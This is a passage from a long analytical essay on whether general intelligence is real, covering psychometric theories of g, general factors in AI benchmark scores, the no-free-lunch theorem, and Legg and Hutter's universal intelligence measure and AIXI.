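*a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub> Σ *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here *a*<sub>i</sub> sets the speed of growth, *K*<sub>i</sub> is the level the ability would reach unaided, and *M*<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. With only two abilities and the same *M* in both directions, growth stops when each ability equals its own *K* plus *M* times the other.

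If *M* is 0.25, a child with both *K*s at 100 ends up with both abilities at 133. A child with *K*s of 120 and 100 reaches about 155 and 139, so an advantage in one resource improves both abilities. If the two *K*s vary equally and independently from child to child, the final abilities correlate at 0.47, although nothing in the model is common to both at the start. If *M* is 1 or more, the abilities never level off. Van der Maas and colleagues regard that as unrealistic and avoid such values in their simulations.

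Mutualism is more plausible than an explanation based on thousands of coin tosses, but direct support for it is limited. If abilities become linked by improving one another, *g* should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that rise could have come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. Given the important limitations the paper acknowledges, this result is more a failure to confirm mutualism than a refutation of it.

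### Overlapping processes and bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but is more specific about what overlaps. Most tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests share these executive processes.

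Thomson's processes add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory this is true only within a domain. Across domains the probabilities multiply, so a person who fails the executive part of a problem gets it wrong however good their vocabulary is. Suppose two people would pass the verbal part of a problem 90% and 50% of the time. If both pass the executive part 90% of the time, they solve 81% and 45% of such problems. If both pass it only 20% of the time, they solve 18% and 10%, and the gap between them shrinks from 36 percentage points to 8. The theory therefore predicts that *g* will account for more of the variance in groups with weaker executive processes. Kovacs and Conway offer this as an explanation for why the positive manifold is stronger in some populations than in others.

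On this view *g* is a result of the correlations between abilities, much as socioeconomic status sums up income and education without causing either. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ as an index of specific abilities. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a 2016 reply, suggests a compromise in which *g* has many separate biological sources but is still a real common cause at the psychological level. The disagreement is fairly narrow, because a handful of executive processes that most tests need is close to a general ability. The main difference is that two people can be weak in different processes.

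### Gould's and Gardner's criticisms

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He added that the same correlations can be described without a dominant general factor, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone had done in the 1930s using several separate "primary mental abilities".

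Defenders of *g* reply that Thurstone's abilities turned out to correlate with each other, which brings back a general factor at a higher level. Not all of them made the mistake Gould described. Kovacs and Conway quote Jensen's statement that *g* is "not a mental or cognitive process". Jensen explained that you can find a process by observing one person, but you have to observe several to find a factor. Gould was right that extracting a factor doesn't establish a cause. But he did not show that the correlations are an artefact, and the agreement between test batteries makes it hard to argue that they are.

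The psychologist Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), proposing seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for the natural world. His evidence included prodigies with one outstanding talent and patients who had lost one ability and kept others.

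Such cases show that a person can be much better at one ability than another, but not that abilities are uncorrelated in the population. In Spearman's data, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with telling pitches apart. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The mainly cognitive tests, including the linguistic, logical and spatial ones, loaded substantially on one general factor, while the bodily tests loaded on it much less. Gardner objected that tests of this kind rely too heavily on linguistic and logical skills. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves his theory without the independent measures that could confirm it. There is good support for the weaker claim that people have real strengths that *g* doesn't capture. Johnson and colleagues found that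 about half of the variation in ability lay outside the general factor, and that tests could measure much of that half reliably.

### What *g* predicts about school and work

Tests of general ability predict school results well. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, totaling more than 105,000 people, and found a corrected correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found that *g* at age eleven correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their national examination results at sixteen. The second correlation is higher partly because each factor is extracted from many scores, which makes it less noisy than individual grades.

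The estimated correlation between general mental ability and job performance has fallen. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review put it at 0.51, the standard figure for two decades. Krakauer still calls *g* a strong predictor of job performance, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimate to 0.31. The difference comes largely from a correction for restricted range. Employers can rate only the people they hire, who vary less in ability than the applicants did, and this lowers the observed correlation. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied large corrections to many studies of existing employees that needed little correction. In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that leaving such studies uncorrected makes the estimate too low.

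When Sackett and another group of colleagues combined studies from this century, the average correlation was even lower, at 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. At 0.51, test scores would account for about a quarter of the variance in job performance. At 0.31 they account for about a tenth, and at 0.22 for about a twentieth. A correlation of 0.22 is still useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but it is a weak basis for treating *g* as the main thing that makes people effective. Prediction also doesn't identify a cause, because an index of many separate abilities can predict performance as well as a single ability can.

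### From differences among people to a single agent

Good's argument requires something that a designer can increase in one machine, but *g* describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limits but no *g*, because there would be no one else to differ from.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues tested whether abilities vary together within a person as they do across people. They gave 101 young adults nine tasks on about a hundred days each. Across people, perceptual speed had a loading of 0.27 on the general factor. Within people, once the researchers had removed the effects of practice, its average loading was −0.06, so people's memory was not generally better than usual on days when they were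 unusually fast. The two kinds of memory tested did still rise and fall together. Daily fluctuations are not the same as lasting changes to a brain, so a single quantity that affects all abilities could exist without showing up in this study. But the structure of differences between people is clearly not a reliable guide to the structure within one person.

The rival explanations also differ in what a designer would have to do to raise general ability. If *g* has one cause, increasing that cause improves every ability. In the eight-process example, improving process 1 raises scores on three tests and improving process 5 raises the score on only one, so general progress takes many separate improvements. In the mutualism example, raising one *K* from 100 to 120 adds about 21 points to that ability and only 5 to the other, and those 5 depend on the two abilities developing together.

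A factor also leaves out whatever everyone in the group has in common. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle that can only be solved by telling coloured triangles apart. Colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people with normal sight, though it could explain many of them among people with impaired colour vision. Human *g* may likewise reveal little about abilities that nearly all people share, such as learning a first language or recognising objects, and another species or a machine may differ from us most in these abilities. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, but that factor describes differences among mice and does not place a mouse and a person on the same scale. A general factor among machines would not by itself place them on the human scale either.

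## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Developers and outside testers score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. To look for a general factor, researchers treat each AI model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test, then check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. They do, and more consistently than people do across mental tests. But models differ from people in several ways that would make their scores correlate even if the models had no general ability.

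Some researchers extract a factor much as Spearman did. Others use the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures more of their variance than any other. If every pair of *K* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the first component captures (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. When *r* is 0.5, this is 54% for twelve benchmarks and 62.5% for four. Even four unrelated benchmarks give 25%, so a high percentage means less with few benchmarks.

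### What the factor studies found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies and kept 591. They compared the models' scores on twelve tests, including school mathematics, history and common-sense sentence completion. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

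Some of that strength comes from the tests. Nine of the twelve were parts of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and none of the twelve measured spatial ability, memory or speed. The tests were also long, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. Below the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. They had expected four broad abilities like those in Carroll's hierarchy, but that model didn't fit the data.

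The general factor also appears in newer data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one of the three tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern, are a standard measure of reasoning in psychology. If machines had the same general factor as people, this test should have been closely related to it. However, with at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

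*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors rather than one in a sample of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with the other two, so the factors weren't independent.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as developers adopt new methods. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Most of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Across those 19, the first component captured 90% of the variance. He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

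| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that developers had all taken the same approach, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise.

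The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% one time in twenty. With four models, random scores would give about 60% on average. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

He relies more on a comparison that adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. He argues that general progress can't explain this drop, because little progress occurs between models released within a few months of each other. But the second period lasted thirteen months, about twice as long as the third, and MATH scores in his sample rose by 34 percentage points a year. Progress over time could therefore have raised the earlier figure more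 than the later one. The decline may be real, but its size is very uncertain. When he pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten pairs among the five benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. If a researcher subtracts each model's average score from its five benchmark scores, the five remainders must add up to zero. If the remainders also vary equally, they correlate at −0.25 on average, even if no model gave up one ability for another. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive, MATH with GPQA and GSM8K with HumanEval, are more informative. They suggest that difficult reasoning and routine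 step-by-step work are partly separate abilities.

### Why scores could rise together without a general ability

The most obvious reason benchmark scores correlate is that later models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two unrelated abilities both improve by 10 points a year, and individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two scores will correlate at about 0.68 among models released evenly over five years, but at only about 0.08 among models released within a single year.

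Krakauer tested this explanation by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend from its scores. The average correlation among his five core benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time accounts for some of the general factor, but models that score above the trend on one benchmark still tend to score above it on the others.

Overlapping training data could explain part of the remainder. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that has absorbed more of it will do better on law, medicine and history together. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and rivals watch, so a company with a large budget can improve its model on all of them through separate projects, and the results will look like one general ability. Human test scores have no close equivalent, because people are not designed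 to do well on a published list of tests.

Saturation, by contrast, usually weakens a benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so the remaining differences between them are small and partly noise. Leading models were already scoring near the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K by late 2024, which may be another reason for the drop in Krakauer's last period.

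### Separating capability from size and test design

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. So two valid mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with a history quiz. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between AI benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly less, 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories. A high mathematics score is therefore weak evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

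Kearns tried to separate capability from two other influences on scores, the design of the test and the size of the model, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. His data covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. He started from a formula that examiners use for multiple-choice questions:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

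Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *β* is the task's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and *c* is the score that guessing would produce. The correction for guessing matters because the tasks offered between 2 and 19 options. A score of 55% is a tenth of the way from the guessing score to a perfect score when there are two options, but a little over halfway when there are nineteen. Kearns then let each capability depend on the logarithm of the model's size, with an error term for quirks such as the wording of a question.

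Without these corrections, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Model size explained about 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a proxy for size. With both corrections, the dominant factor split into three main ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, his own results show that correcting for size did not split the factor. When he corrected for test design but not size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. His method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could reappear at a higher level, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities. The full model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method based on principal components, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

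A simpler calculation in the thesis is more useful. The average rank correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, and the remaining correlation is about as strong as the correlations among human mental tests.

It is also unclear whether researchers should subtract the effect of size at all. If being larger makes models more capable in general, removing the effect of size also removes some of that capability. Psychologists who propose brain size as a cause of *g* don't take its correlation with *g* as proof that *g* is an illusion. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, which they treat as a sign that larger models have more general ability. A researcher who regards size as a distraction could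 draw the opposite conclusion from the same correlation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The index is based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. Few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks saturate while new ones appear, so the index relies on overlaps. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B help compare the difficulty of A and C.

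The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles the one for multiple-choice questions, but has no term for guessing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A computer program finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

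Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It may move these two reference points as it adds models and benchmarks. It estimates every other model's score relative to them and gives each score a range it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. By the formula, a model at 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so measuring progress at that level requires harder benchmarks.

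The index has no maximum. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale from the start, so the single scale is an assumption of the method rather than a finding. How well that scale reproduces the actual scores can count as evidence, and Epoch AI reports a very good match.

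Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data to see what the single number leaves out. The first component captures about half of the variance. This is well below Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because there are more benchmarks and they cover more varied tasks, including playing games, operating a computer and designing mechanical parts. The exact share is uncertain because the analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models.

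A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if, relative to their general level, they are better at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, and worse at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the scores reflect this. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

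### A profile instead of one number

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They scored AI models on ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a descendant of Carroll's hierarchy. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

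A single index would hide that zero. The zero matters in practice because an assistant that can't retain what it learns one day has to learn it again the next, however good it is at mathematics. The total still depends on weighting the areas equally, which is as open to dispute as any other weighting. Only a score of 100% doesn't depend on the weights, because a system must meet the standard in all ten areas to reach it.

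The categories come from research on people, and they may not describe how abilities group in machines. Ilić and Gignac tested four categories from the same theory and couldn't fit them to their models. Kearns argues more generally that researchers should derive AI capabilities from AI data instead of using human categories. This is a good reason not to treat the profile as a description of a model's inner structure, but a weaker objection to using it as a checklist, because the checklist is meant to compare machines with people.

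Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the idea of an underlying intelligence and evaluating a model's generality instead, starting from its expected performance across a wide range of tasks. As evidence, they show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. But voters also respond to tone and length, so the different rankings are weak evidence about whether models have a general ability.

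Their proposal also needs weights, because calculating an expected score requires deciding how often each task occurs. They add a second measure, which rates a model as more general if its successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty. On its own, this measure would oddly rate a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as about thirty times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10.

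### What would show that the factor is a real capacity

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each require separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

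Correlations would be better evidence for the deep world if they held among models with the same size, release date, training data and budget. Krakauer removed the effect of release date and Kearns removed the effect of size, and much of the correlation remained both times. Neither removed both effects or could account for how much effort a developer had put into each benchmark. These results make it unlikely that the factor comes only from release date or only from size, but they are compatible with the contingent world.

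A stricter test would use a task unlike anything in a model's training. If the general factor is a real capacity, the model's general score should predict how well it does on that task. Epoch AI suggests looking for such a benchmark but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also get more attention, which would make the factor look weaker than it is. Another problem is that a model may reason well but fail a task because it sees poorly, as with the picture version of Raven's matrices.

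Developers could also run an experiment that psychologists can't run on people: give several copies of one model the same amount of extra training, each in a different subject, and then test them all on subjects left out of that training. Broad gains would support the deep world, especially if the subjects had little in common, while gains confined to the trained subject and its close neighbours would support the contingent world. "Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents didn't make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though they might buy such data even if training in one field helped in others.

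In either world, AI systems can keep improving on every benchmark for as long as developers can supply the data and computing power. The two worlds differ in how much work each improvement takes. In the contingent world, a machine that became a far better programmer would not become a better biologist as a result, and people or machines would have to do the work on biology separately. The link that Chalmers's argument needs between one self-improving capacity and all the others would therefore be weak.

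## Scoring an agent over all possible problems

Benchmarks and mental tests cover only the tasks someone chose to include. Scoring agents on every possible problem would avoid that choice, but someone would still have to decide how much each problem counts. If they all count equally, every agent gets the same average score. Some researchers conclude from this that general intelligence is impossible, while others conclude that the problems shouldn't count equally.

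### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), practitioners already knew this intuitively.

A version for prediction is small enough to prove in full. Three coin flips can come out in eight ways. A prediction rule guesses each flip in advance and may use the results so far. Both rules in the table guess heads first. After that, "Repeat" guesses the previous flip's result, and "Switch" guesses the opposite.

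| Sequence | Repeat: correct guesses | Switch: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 2 |
| HTH | 1 | 3 |
| HTT | 2 | 2 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 0 | 2 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 |
| TTT | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5. Whatever the results so far, half of the sequences that begin with those results continue with heads and half with tails, so any guess is right in half of them. Each rule therefore makes four correct guesses at each of the three positions, or 12 over the eight sequences.

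The tie disappears if some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose HHH and TTT each come up 35% of the time, and the other six sequences 5% each. Repeat then averages 2.1 correct guesses and Switch 0.9.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods tie on a finite set of functions if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the outputs of any function in it always produces another function in the set. Maps of hills are not closed under permutation, because shuffling the heights on a real map produces noise that doesn't resemble any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

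### Prediction in a world with patterns

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to defend his informal ordering of methods from less to more general. His reply to Chollet for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares three ways of predicting the next flip:

- A fixed guess puts the chance of heads at 73%, whatever has happened so far.
- Laplace's rule of succession puts it at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6.
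- Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out in full.

The table shows how often each method would be right in the long run if it always chose the likelier side, or heads when both sides were equally likely.

| Source of the flips | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Solomonoff induction |
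|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| HTT, repeated | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| TH, repeated | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Yudkowsky places people between Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction, because a person would soon notice that the coin flips keep repeating HTT. He also points out that the more general methods lose little when the coin is fair.

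The fourth row shows that a more general method need not dominate a less general one. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads at close to 50%, which is reasonable, but its guesses are always one step behind the sequence. Solomonoff induction also does badly on some sequences, such as one that contradicts every guess it makes, although no computer program could generate that sequence. Yudkowsky's ordering therefore depends on what the world is like. If every sequence were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip.

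### The argument that nothing is generally intelligent

In his 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, also said that general intelligence doesn't exist on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that people only seem general to themselves. Two months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, used the theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task.

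With its assumptions filled in, the argument from the theorem runs:

1. An agent is generally intelligent only if it beats chance on average over all possible problems.
2. In that average, every problem counts equally.
3. When every problem counts equally, no agent beats chance.
4. Therefore no agent is generally intelligent.

Neither side disputes step 3, which is the theorem. Yudkowsky denies step 2. He argues that in our world, a coin that has landed heads a million times is more likely to land heads again, so problems with patterns should count for more. He accepts that people would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but he doesn't think that matters in practice.

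Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denies step 1. He replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, meaning they come close to an idealised computer that can run any program. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

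Yudkowsky's reply is the stronger of the two, because Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory could also learn anything computable by trying every program in turn, and nobody would call it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

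But that fraction is tiny only because it again counts all problems equally. There are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible rules that answer yes or no based on twenty yes-or-no facts, and almost all of them are so patternless that writing one down takes about a million bits. People can't learn those rules, but they rarely have a reason to.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists because an agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has an amount approaching zero for each. This would follow if every task needed its own solution, but a child who learns long multiplication can solve infinitely many problems with one method. How much of an agent's ability carries over from task to task has to be measured and can't be derived from the theorem.

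LeCun's favourite example is chess, which he says people play terribly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. Both are right, because losing to computers shows that people are far from the best possible players but doesn't show that they can learn only a few kinds of task.

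Chollet made a more careful case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He acknowledged that the theorem gives equal weight to all problems, unlike our universe, and turned to evidence about people. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They also pack shapes well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. These results support the claim that human intelligence is specialised much better than the theorem does. They don't show that it is narrow, and Chollet himself finds it remarkable how far human abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped them.

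### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter also reject equal weights. They score an agent by its expected reward in every computable environment and give simpler environments more weight:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
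- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes *μ* to a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
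- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum over all the environments in *E*.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. A toy example with three environments and two agents shows how this works, though real programs would be much longer.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of two buttons always pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
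| The two buttons take turns to pay | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.8/2 + 0.5/4 + 0.1/8, or about 0.54, and the chess program scores 0.35. With equal weights, the chess program would score higher, averaging 0.53 to the learner's 0.47. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They are less sure about people, but suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than a person, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

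The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations also doesn't obviously justify giving more weight to success in simple environments, since the environments that matter most to people, such as other people, are far from simple.

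Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

### AIXI

Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

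1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced the observations and rewards so far.
2. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history.
3. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on what happens next, it calculates the expected future reward across all these environments.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

No computer could run AIXI, because it needs the exact value of *K* and would have to consider far too many futures. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the measure is the expected reward under a certain set of weights, and that AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward under those weights. AIXI's score is therefore the maximum on the scale by definition, whatever the limits on real machines, and is not independent evidence that the scale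 measures intelligence.

### How the score depends on the reference machine

Any computer that can run every program can serve as the reference machine. A translator of fixed length lets a program written for one such machine run on another, so switching machines changes every *K* by at most that length. Legg and Hutter saw this as some protection against bias towards any culture or species. They admitted that switching machines can change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

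It is significant in the toy example. Suppose another machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, the alternating buttons take 2 and the constant button takes 3. The chess program would then score 0.61 and the learner 0.28.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no general limit to such reversals. In their notation, *ξ* is a universal mixture, which is an average over all computable environments that gives each of them some positive weight. Every choice of reference machine yields such a mixture, and *Υ*<sub>*ξ*</sub> is the intelligence score that uses its weights. They derive three results, which hold for every *ε* greater than 0, however small:

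- For any *ξ*, there is a *ξ*′ such that the AIXI built with *ξ*′ scores less than *ε* above the lowest possible score on *Υ*<sub>*ξ*</sub>.
- For the AIXI built with any *ξ*, there is a *ξ*′ such that this AIXI scores at most *ε* on *Υ*<sub>*ξ*′</sub>, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − *ε*.
- For any computable agent *π*, there is a *ξ*′ such that *π* scores within *ε* of the highest possible score on *Υ*<sub>*ξ*′</sub>.

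The proof that AIXI scores low on another measure starts from AIXI's first action. It puts almost all the weight on an environment that never gives any reward after that action and gives the maximum reward after any other. The proof about computable agents uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what *π* would do, and gives no reward from the first deviation onwards. With enough weight on that environment, even an agent that does nothing can come close to the top score.

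Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. This is a notable concession, since Hutter invented AIXI and helped propose the measure. Every agent still has a definite score once the reference machine is fixed, but choosing the machine means choosing the weights, a choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary.

A defender could reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived and that any sensible machine would give similar rankings. One way to exclude contrived machines is to allow only those with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter considered this and objected that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. The guarantee would also be weak, because even with 10-bit translators, an agent's score could change by a factor of up to 1,024 on a scale from 0 to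 1. Sensible machines may agree far more closely than that. Legg and Hutter expect them to, but gave no proof.

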